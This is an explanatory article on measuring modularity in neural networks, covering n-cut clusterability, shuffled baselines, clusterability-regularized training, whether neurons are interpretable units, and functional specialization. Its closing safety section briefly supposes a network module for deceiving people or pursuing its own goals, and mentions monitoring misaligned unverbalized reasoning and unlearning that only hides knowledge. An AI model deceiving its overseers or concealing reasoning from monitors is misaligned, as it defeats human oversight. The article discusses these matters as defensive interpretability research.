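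Shuffling a whole layer destroys both the built-in tag groups and whatever the network has learned, so it can't separate their effects. A better baseline would shuffle same-tag weights only among same-tag positions and cross-tag weights only among cross-tag positions. The shuffled copies would keep the built-in groups, so a lower score in the trained network than in the copies would have to come from training.

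The method achieved little in CNNs. Filan and colleagues used a milder setting, $\beta = 0.8$, which multiplies same-tag weights by 2.8. Before pruning, all ten small CNNs scored better than all their shuffled copies, but the gaps were only about 0.1. After pruning, none of the ten scored better than all its copies, and neither did any of the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, with or without pruning.

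The milder setting doesn't fully explain this. It puts 28% of the edge weight inside tags, so ten clusters that match the tags would each have 72% of their edge weight going to other clusters. A division into twelve would then have an n-cut of about 9.2. The small CNNs trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 10.53, much closer to the 10.69 of CNNs with ordinary initialization. Training apparently erased most of the built-in groups in the CNNs but left them in place in the MLPs. Measuring the n-cut during training would show when the groups disappear.

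### Splitting one layer at a time

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) adapted spectral clustering to single layers. Their method treats a weight matrix as a bipartite graph between input and output neurons. It divides each entry by the square roots of its row and column totals, computes the $k$ leading singular vectors of the result, and runs k-means separately on the input and output neurons. In a second variant, the entries measure how similarly the weights' gradients behave during training, on the idea that weights that change together belong together.

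The 2024 paper scores a division by the fraction of weight inside clusters. It calls this fraction "enmeshment", which is confusing because a high value means that the clusters are barely entangled. In the follow-up, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, the score uses squared weights and has the name clusterability:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2} .$$

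Squaring the weights prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling and makes large cross-cluster weights count for more. A random division into $k$ equal clusters scores about $1/k$.

By this measure, networks trained in the ordinary way are highly enmeshed. A layer of a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 scored only about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance gives 0.5, and it scored lower with more clusters. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two clusters, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight.

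The last two scores are slightly below chance, which is odd for an algorithm designed to find good divisions, possibly because the printed algorithm has no step to match the clusters of sending neurons with those of receiving neurons. If the two sets of clusters were paired at random, even a perfectly divided layer would score about $1/k$ on average. The scores may instead be for arbitrary blocks of neurons, which the 2025 paper uses for training. In either case, they are weak evidence that the original weights have no better division.

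To separate the clusters, both papers add the score to the training objective. For a set of layers $u$, the network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum_u C_u ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much separation counts relative to the task. In 2024 the researchers trained for one epoch, found clusters in the weights, and trained for ten more epochs with the extra term. The networks performed about as well as before and scored 0.99.

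In 2025 the researchers dropped the clustering step and assigned equal blocks of neighboring neurons as the clusters, usually from the first training step. Clustering had provided a better starting point, but this made no difference in the end. The choice of blocks doesn't matter in a new network because the neurons within a layer are interchangeable. A high score therefore reflects boundaries that the researchers chose themselves. They compare the score with $1/k$ and with networks trained without the extra term, but not with shuffled weights. A shuffle would add little because the training objective rewards the score directly.

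The clearest success was a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. Every component became completely clusterable, and the network still solved the task. It appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer trained on this problem.

The researchers fine-tuned existing language models on Wikipedia text. Two epochs raised Pythia-70m's score from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. In GPT-2 small, they measured how far they could separate each MLP weight matrix individually before performance suffered. They could separate the input matrices further than the output matrices, except in the first layer.

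Pythia's clusters score 0.97 even though many weak connections remain between them, because squaring makes small weights count for very little. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the positions in a matrix lie between clusters. If those positions hold 3.4% of the squared weight, a typical weight between clusters is about 11% as large as one inside a cluster. There are three times as many weights between clusters as inside them, so together they make up about a quarter of the absolute weight, which the n-cut is based on. By that measure, Pythia's clusters are still much more separate than those of the pruned MLPs.

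### Do the clusters do different jobs?

The researchers tested whether a cluster is sufficient for recognizing a class by setting the activations of all the other clusters to zero, and whether it is necessary by setting only its own activations to zero. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into four clusters, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks. The 2024 paper concluded that clusters specialize by label, and the first version of the 2025 paper repeated this conclusion.

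These tests can make any network look specialized. After losing three quarters of a layer, a network may label nearly every image "truck", and its accuracy on trucks will then be close to 100%. Counting how many other images it labels "truck" would expose this. Random groups of neurons in an ordinary network will also differ in which classes they affect, so clusters must differ by more than random groups do to show specialization.

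The third version of the 2025 paper, renamed *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reached a different conclusion. As Zhang (2026) reports in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the CNNs trained for clusterability had smaller circuits for each class, but their clusters were no more specialized for classes. Although training separated the clusters cleanly, it did not make them modules in the sense used here.

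The experiment on GPT-2 small is also ambiguous. The researchers divided the model into four clusters, took predictions that the intact model got right, and left one cluster on at a time. According to one description, most predictions of the model trained for clusterability need only one or two clusters, while a large share of the ordinary model's predictions need three or four. But according to the appendix, the numbers count the clusters that fail on their own. If only one fails, each of the other three can make the correct prediction alone.

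That would be closer to redundancy than to specialization. It could also mean that many predictions hardly depend on these neurons, since a transformer's skip connections carry information past them. Still, none of the four clusters was sufficient on its own for about 30% of the ordinary model's predictions, compared with about 1% of the other model's.

The result on circuit size has held up across versions. For each class, the researchers removed connections one by one as long as the network could still recognize that class, then counted the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more weights than the clustered network's, with differences ranging from 33% to 90% depending on the class. On MNIST, the average difference was about 38%.

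Part of this reduction may follow from the training method. In a layer with four cleanly separated clusters, three quarters of the weights are close to zero, so a circuit through that layer has fewer useful connections to include. Counting neurons as well as weights would help show whether the computation itself became simpler.

Golechha and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to expect simpler networks. The number of nearly independent features that a layer of $n$ neurons can represent grows exponentially with $n$. If the layer is split into blocks that can't share features, each block has its own, much lower limit, and the layer's limit is the sum of these instead of their product. This argument is about the maximum number of features a layer could represent, so it doesn't show that a trained network uses fewer. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that separation also reduces the range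 of functions a network can express.

### Graphs of transformer weights

Zhang's study is the most direct application of Filan and colleagues' method to transformers, although it used image classifiers, not language models. Zhang treated each MLP block of DeiT-III as a graph of 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, and used spectral clustering to divide it into 12 clusters. Zhang then compared each block with 20 layer-shuffled copies and, after pruning, with 20 copies that kept the pattern of remaining connections.

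| DeiT-III | N-cut below layer shuffles | N-cut below topology-preserving shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 0.27 | – |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 0.48 |

The unpruned model already scored better than its shuffled copies, and fine-tuning without pruning didn't change the gap. The gap between the model and copies with the same pattern of connections hardly changed between 10% and 70% pruning. Most of the growth therefore came from which weights the pruning removed, consistent with the earlier results for MLPs.

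The pruning rule may have contributed. It ranks weights by their size multiplied by the activity of the input, and removes the same fraction from every receiving neuron. Receiving neurons therefore keep equal numbers of connections, but very active inputs probably keep far more than less active ones. A layer shuffle evens out this difference. When Zhang ranked weights by size alone, the gap at 70% pruning was smaller against layer shuffles (0.48) and larger against topology-preserving shuffles (0.39), which fits this explanation.

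Zhang also reports cluster sizes, which earlier studies left out. In the pruned models, about 40% of the clusters contained less than 1% of a block's neurons, twice the share in the unpruned model. A typical division had about five of these tiny clusters and seven substantial ones. The tiny clusters together held at most 1.5% of the neurons.

The more clusterable weights didn't make the model's decisions simpler. Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other internal values) that still reproduced the model's decisions about a class. Across 100 classes, these sets contained 15.0% of the nodes in the unpruned model and 15.8% after 70% pruning. The sets from the pruned model contained about a third as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around sparse or clustered weights, whereas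 pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organized.

A graph of a whole language model needs a different kind of edge. Its attention heads, which move information between words, and its MLP neurons all write to and read from a shared list of values known as the residual stream, so no single weight joins a component to another in a later layer. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures each connection by how well the directions one component writes to match the directions another reads from:

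$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert} ,$$

where $W$ is the matrix with which the first component writes and $R$ the matrix with which the second reads. Each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible connections and divided the graph with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for divisions with high modularity. This produced five groups, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers, so they are not blocks of consecutive layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads known to copy earlier text when a pattern repeats. Replacing the outputs of this group with their averages removed 95% of the model's copying ability, compared with a median of 2% for random sets of heads from the same layers. Doing this to the five known heads alone removed 61%.

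This is good evidence that weights alone can reveal a group with a distinct function, though Wang chose this group because its function was already known. Wang compares individual connections with randomly rotated matrices and with other pairs of the same kind. Wang also compares the effect of removing the group with that of removing random heads. These tests don't show whether the graph as a whole divides more cleanly than a shuffled one would.

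Other researchers cluster the neurons of language models without using the weights as edges. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) links neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions across ten million prompts. Each link is weighted by how far the number of shared prompts exceeds the number expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies, so neurons don't cluster just because they are influential everywhere.

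The researchers then tested the groups on new prompts. One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Switching off these six changed most such predictions, while switching off six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that are active almost everywhere, largely preserved the predictions even when the researchers switched off all other MLP neurons in those layers. But across all the groups they found, only 10.3% of new prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a group could explain in this way.

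## What a better-than-shuffled score shows

If a trained network has a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, this shows only that the arrangement of its weights, and not just their sizes, allows a cleaner division. The division may still be poor, as in ResNet-34, whose n-cut was less than 1% below its copies' average. The lower n-cut may come from uneven neuron strengths or duplicate neurons, which shuffling a layer destroys along with any groups. The clusters need not match meaningful subtasks, since MLPs that memorized random labels also scored better than their copies. Filan and colleagues conclude only that their results give "hope that networks are also in some sense modular".

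Inferring how a network works from a better-than-shuffled score requires four assumptions, each of which can be wrong: the score reflects what the network computes, strong weights carry most of the information, neurons are the right units of analysis, and separate groups have separate functions.

### One function, several scores

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and have different n-cuts, as the toy network showed earlier when both of its hidden neurons were rescaled. Rescaling just one is enough to mislead an analyst. Suppose the network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs) and has no biases. Multiply the weights into the first lane's hidden neuron by 10 and its outgoing weights by 1/10. Every output stays the same, but the edges between the lanes now have a total weight of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.21, and the volumes of the lanes are 21.41 and 5.21, so the n-cut of the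 lanes rises from 0.18 to

$$\frac{1.21}{21.41} + \frac{1.21}{5.21} \approx 0.29 .$$

The lanes are no longer the division with the lowest n-cut. The first lane's output now has two connections of equal weight, one to each hidden neuron, and moving that output to the second lane lowers the n-cut to 0.28. An analyst who trusted the clusters would wrongly put this output in the second lane, although it still depends mostly on the first input.

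Comparing with shuffled copies doesn't correct for this, because rescaling also changes the weights being shuffled. The original toy network has an n-cut 65% below the average of its shuffles. Rescaling the first hidden neuron leaves the best n-cut only 39% below the new average (0.28 compared with 0.46). Both absolute and relative clusterability therefore depend on a choice of scale that has no effect on what the network does.

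Filan and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They expected their clusterability penalty to encourage such rescaling, because cutting small weights adds little to the n-cut, and they point out that this would not make a network more modular "in any real sense". So when training with the penalty, they scaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias so that their squares added up to 2, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. This procedure turns all the rescaled versions of the toy network into a single network, in which the lanes have an n-cut of 0.18.

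They used this fix only with the penalty. The scores for pruning, dropout, L1 and L2 penalties, and the ImageNet models come from networks with whatever scaling training happened to produce. This makes it harder to compare training methods, since some methods favor a particular scaling. For example, let the squares of a neuron's incoming weights add up to $a^2$ and those of its outgoing weights to $b^2$. Rescaling the neuron by a factor $c$ changes its share of the L2 penalty to

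$$\lambda\left(c^2a^2 + \frac{b^2}{c^2}\right),$$

which is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights are equally large. An L2 penalty thus pushes every neuron toward this balance, while ordinary training has no such pressure. Part of the difference in n-cut between networks trained with and without the penalty could come from scaling alone.

Batch normalization removes some of this freedom in CNNs, because the weight graph cancels any rescaling of a channel's incoming weights. But multiplying the learned factor $\gamma$ and the offset that follows it by 10, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10, still changes the graph without changing the network's function.

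Rescaling every network to a common form before clustering would make the scores more comparable, but the n-cut would generally depend on whether that form fixes the size of each neuron's incoming weights or its outgoing ones. The path measure in *Neural Sculpting* avoids this problem because a factor of 10 in a neuron's incoming weights cancels a factor of 1/10 in its outgoing weights.

### Strong weights can carry no information

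A connection's weight also doesn't reliably show how much information passes through it. Suppose the toy network has its original weights, its first hidden neuron has a bias of −2, and its inputs are between 0 and 1. The weighted sum of that neuron's inputs is at most 1.1, so the neuron never becomes active and the first lane does nothing. Because the weight graph ignores biases, the n-cut is still 0.18 and spectral clustering still finds two lanes. Filan and colleagues exclude neurons that have lost all their connections, but the graph keeps neurons that never respond to any input.

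Even when a neuron is active, the weight of its connection doesn't show how much information the connection carries. Some neurons might register only whether their input is above zero. If the input is above zero for half of all images, the connection conveys one bit per image. If it is above zero for nine images in ten, the connection conveys about 0.47 bits, and if it is above zero for every image, none. These amounts are the same whether the weight is 0.5 or 50, and a connection with a small weight can carry the one bit that determines the network's answer.

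Measuring information requires data, and even then mutual information, the obvious measure, doesn't show whether information passes between two groups of neurons. It is the number of bits that can be learned about one group's activations from the other's. Suppose one part of a network counts dogs and another, unconnected part counts leashes. Photographs with more dogs usually contain more leashes, so the two parts have high mutual information.

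Subtracting the information that two groups both get from the image doesn't help, because the image determines every activation in a network without randomness. Once the image is known, one group's activations add no information about another's, so the remaining mutual information is zero even between groups that depend on each other completely.

An experimenter can get around this by intervening. Replace the activations of group $B$ with values $b$ drawn from its usual range but unrelated to the current image, and record how group $C$ responds. The information sent from $B$ to $C$ is then

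$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(b))\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(b))}{\sum_{b'} P(b')\,P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(b'))} ,$$

where $\mathrm{do}(b)$ means that the experimenter has set $B$ to $b$, as opposed to observing it there. For the dogs and leashes this is zero, because changing the dog count leaves the leash count as it was. If $C$ copies a neuron in $B$ that is on half the time, it is one bit.

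By this standard, a network is modular if it divides into groups that send each other little information. Finding the best such division would take far more computation than spectral clustering, because every candidate requires running the network many times. Forcing a group into a state that doesn't fit the image can also make the rest of the network behave in ways it normally never would. A sensible compromise might be to find a division with spectral clustering and then test it with interventions.

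*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* contains a crude experiment of this kind. The researchers divided one MLP, trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout, into ten clusters. They split each cluster by layer and switched off the resulting pieces one or two at a time. If $\ell$ is the loss of accuracy, the extra damage from switching off piece $Y$ when piece $X$ is already off is

$$\delta(Y, X) = \ell(X \cup Y) - \ell(X) .$$

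They counted $Y$ as important given $X$ if this extra damage exceeded one percentage point and was larger than for each of 50 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. When an earlier piece no longer mattered once a later one was off, they conjectured that the earlier piece sends all its information to the later one. The dependencies they found included links between pieces of the same cluster, as one would expect if strong weights carried the information.

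Another possible explanation is that the two pieces help with the same images without exchanging anything. If switching off one already makes the network misclassify those images, switching off the other can't cause further errors on them.

The activation graphs of Hod and colleagues partly answer the objection about information, because their edges come from correlations on real data instead of from weights. But correlation, like mutual information, can't distinguish neurons that share information from neurons that send it to each other, so it would connect the dog counter to the leash counter. Hod and colleagues also measured activations before the ReLU, because a strongly negative value may indicate that a feature is clearly absent. A neuron that never becomes active can therefore still have strong edges.

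### Are neurons the right units?

Spectral clustering assigns every neuron to exactly one cluster, which makes sense only if each neuron does roughly one thing. A toy linear network with two unconnected paths has an n-cut of 0. If we replace its two hidden neurons with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and adjust the outgoing weights to undo the mixing, the outputs don't change. But all eight weights now have an absolute value of 0.71, and the best n-cut is 1.0. The two computations are still separate directions in the space of the hidden layer's activations, but the weight graph no longer shows this separation.

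With ReLUs, this exchange would change the outputs, because a ReLU acts on each neuron individually. There is therefore some reason for training to line up computations with neurons, though the match need not be complete, and many researchers came to believe that training mostly doesn't line them up. One famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, in which unrelated features overlap.

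*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges that view. Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable on their own, considering each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

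According to Cammarata, many neurons that look mixed have expanded to detect related features. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Architecture also matters. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 was easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. If architecture has this effect, neurons may be good units for clustering in some architectures and poor ones in others, and the estimate for Qwen3-32B can't be assumed to apply to the MLPs and VGGs of 2021.

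Research at Anthropic offers a different kind of support for treating neurons as units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to inputs that look unrelated, such as a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

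That neuron is easy to interpret but hard to cluster. It belongs partly with neurons for computer security and partly with neurons for the Bible if grouped by its causes, but with neurons that produce names if grouped by its effect. Lange and colleagues found the same conflict between causes and effects in MLPs. Evidence that neurons are meaningful units therefore makes it more defensible to use them as the nodes of a weight graph, but doesn't show that the graph divides them correctly.

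Readable neurons wouldn't make groups unnecessary either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Each prediction also depends on many neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In the model tested, keeping only the strongest 8% or so of neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%.

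*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, the short unit of text that a model predicts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. Reading that many neurons one by one is slow even if each is clear, so the original reason for looking for groups remains.

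### Separate groups without separate jobs

Hod and colleagues tested whether clusters have distinct functions by comparing each one, layer by layer, with 19 random groups of the same size. They switched off each group and measured the loss of accuracy. They also generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible, because related neurons should respond to the same image. To combine the results, they averaged the negative logarithm of each cluster's rank, which gives 0.98 if clusters are like random groups. For damage to accuracy, clusters found from the weights of whole networks scored between 1.29 and 2.54, so unusually many of them were important. However, the average cluster mattered less than random groups in three of the five networks. Single images activated these clusters about 9% and 12% more strongly than random groups in the two ImageNet VGGs, but no more strongly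 in the three smaller networks. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, clusters from activation graphs responded about twice as strongly as random groups, although the researchers saw no clear overall advantage for either kind of graph. The clusters were generally no more specific to particular classes than random groups. These tests can pick out groups worth studying, but they don't identify what a group does.

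In a more controlled experiment, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman started with the structure and tested how much of it a network needs before its parts specialize. Their network had two halves of 100 neurons each and was recurrent, meaning that its neurons fed back into one another over several time steps. Each half received its own MNIST digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half could do its part by recognizing its own digit and sending the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd.

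The researchers fixed the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the halves, from a single connection in each direction to all 10,000. This sets the modularity of the connections:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which is 0 when everything connects to everything and approaches 0.5 when the halves are separate. They then measured specialization in three ways:

- They gave each half a narrow output channel of five neurons, retrained only the final connections, and compared how well the half could report each digit.
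- They searched for the 5% of weights most useful for recognizing one digit, and counted how many lay in each half.
- They kept one digit the same while the other varied, and measured how similar a half's activity remained.

Specialization began to rise by the first and third measures only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, which means that fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves were present. By the second measure, it rose from the start, but not substantially until $Q$ reached about 0.4. At a $Q$ of 0.35, there could be little or no specialization.

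These thresholds are easier to compare with the clustering experiments when converted to n-cuts. For two equal halves with equally weighted connections, the n-cut is $1 - 2Q$. A modularity of 0.49 therefore corresponds to an n-cut of 0.02, or a 1% chance that a connection leads to the other half. In pruned MNIST networks, the chance that a connection leads out of its cluster was 74%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a random division gives 50% with two clusters and about 92% with twelve. Even so, the MNIST networks are much closer to a random division than to the separation at which Béna and Goodman saw specialization begin.

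The network with a modularity of 0.35 has an n-cut of 0.30, whereas spreading its connections at random over both halves would give an n-cut close to 1. It would easily score better than its shuffled copies, even though its halves might not specialize at all.

However, Béna and Goodman imposed the boundary before training, so the network had to learn with it in place. Spectral clustering divides the network after training, so its clusters could follow the network's functions more closely. Even so, moderate separation is not enough to infer specialization.

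### Separate jobs without separate groups

The reverse also occurs. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks to split a task between two halves without directly training them to separate their weights. One task was to remember two independent bits, and the other was to recover two chaotic signals from their sum. Training minimized the task error, an L2 penalty, and the mutual information between the halves, which a second network estimated.

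The researchers calculated modularity twice, once from the correlations between neurons' activities and once from the absolute values of the weights. The last column of the table converts the weight-based modularity into an approximate n-cut, assuming the halves have equal volumes.

| Task | Modularity of activity | Modularity of weights | N-cut of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit memory | 0.299 | 0.114 | 0.77 |
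| Signal separation | 0.375 | 0.088 | 0.82 |
| Signal separation, no L2 penalty | 0.380 | 0.013 | 0.97 |

The maximum modularity for two equal groups is 0.5, and a random division has an n-cut of about 1. In the signal task, neurons in one half mostly tracked one signal and those in the other half mostly tracked the other, but the weights barely separated the halves. Without the L2 penalty, the activity was just as modular, but the weights had almost no groups.

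In the memory task, activity also became modular sooner than the weights did. Its modularity rose quickly within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while that of the weights grew more gradually. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that the L2 penalty helps a division of labor in the network's activity produce modular weights. If the same is true of image classifiers, a network without clusters in its weights could still have specialized groups of neurons.

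The small figures for the weights reflect a real difference. In the signal task, networks trained without the mutual information term had a weight modularity of −0.005, clearly below 0.088. A weak but reliable structural difference can therefore accompany a strong functional one. A more hopeful reading of the small gaps between trained networks and their shuffled copies is that some of them also accompany strong functional differences, but the n-cut alone can't show which ones do.

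Low mutual information between the two halves of a network doesn't guarantee that they do different jobs either. In half of the 20 memory runs, the weights did not form clear groups. The researchers examined one of these runs and found that one half performed nearly all of the task. The other half's activity was almost entirely random, so the two halves shared hardly any information.

### What clusters could do for safety

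Finding groups with distinct functions could be useful long before anyone understands how those groups work. Neuroscientists can often identify the brain regions that support language or memory without knowing how those regions do it. If a neural network had a module for planning toward its own goals, or for deceiving people, engineers could monitor the module's activity for warning signs. They could also set the module's weights to zero and retrain the network to recover any useful abilities it lost.

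This plan requires more than a low n-cut. The group must perform the dangerous function, and other groups must be unable to take it over. The plan would fail if a copy of the function survived elsewhere, and dropout encourages such redundancy. Retraining could also bring the function back. Brains may be a misleading guide because long connections in a brain use more resources, which favors neighboring neurons working together, and an MLP has no such pressure.

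Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, shows how hard it is to confirm that the knowledge is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who deleted a cluster and saw a behavior disappear could likewise think they had removed something that was only hidden.

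The study also found uses for individual neurons that don't depend on dividing the network. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models after further training.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team once concentrated on breaking whole networks into understandable parts, but now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. Clusters could help with such work if they narrowed down where to look, but only after tests had established what the clusters do.

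A better-than-shuffled score may not reveal goal misgeneralization, which was Filan's original concern. An agent that seeks an object and one that seeks the object's usual location could have identical n-cuts and equally extreme p-values. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* warned in 2020 that people might think a technique offers much more insight than it does, which could create an "invalid sense of assurance" about a system's safety. The paper emphasized that it provided "almost no understanding" of what the groups do, and that its method could not yet be used to infer anything about a network's behavior.
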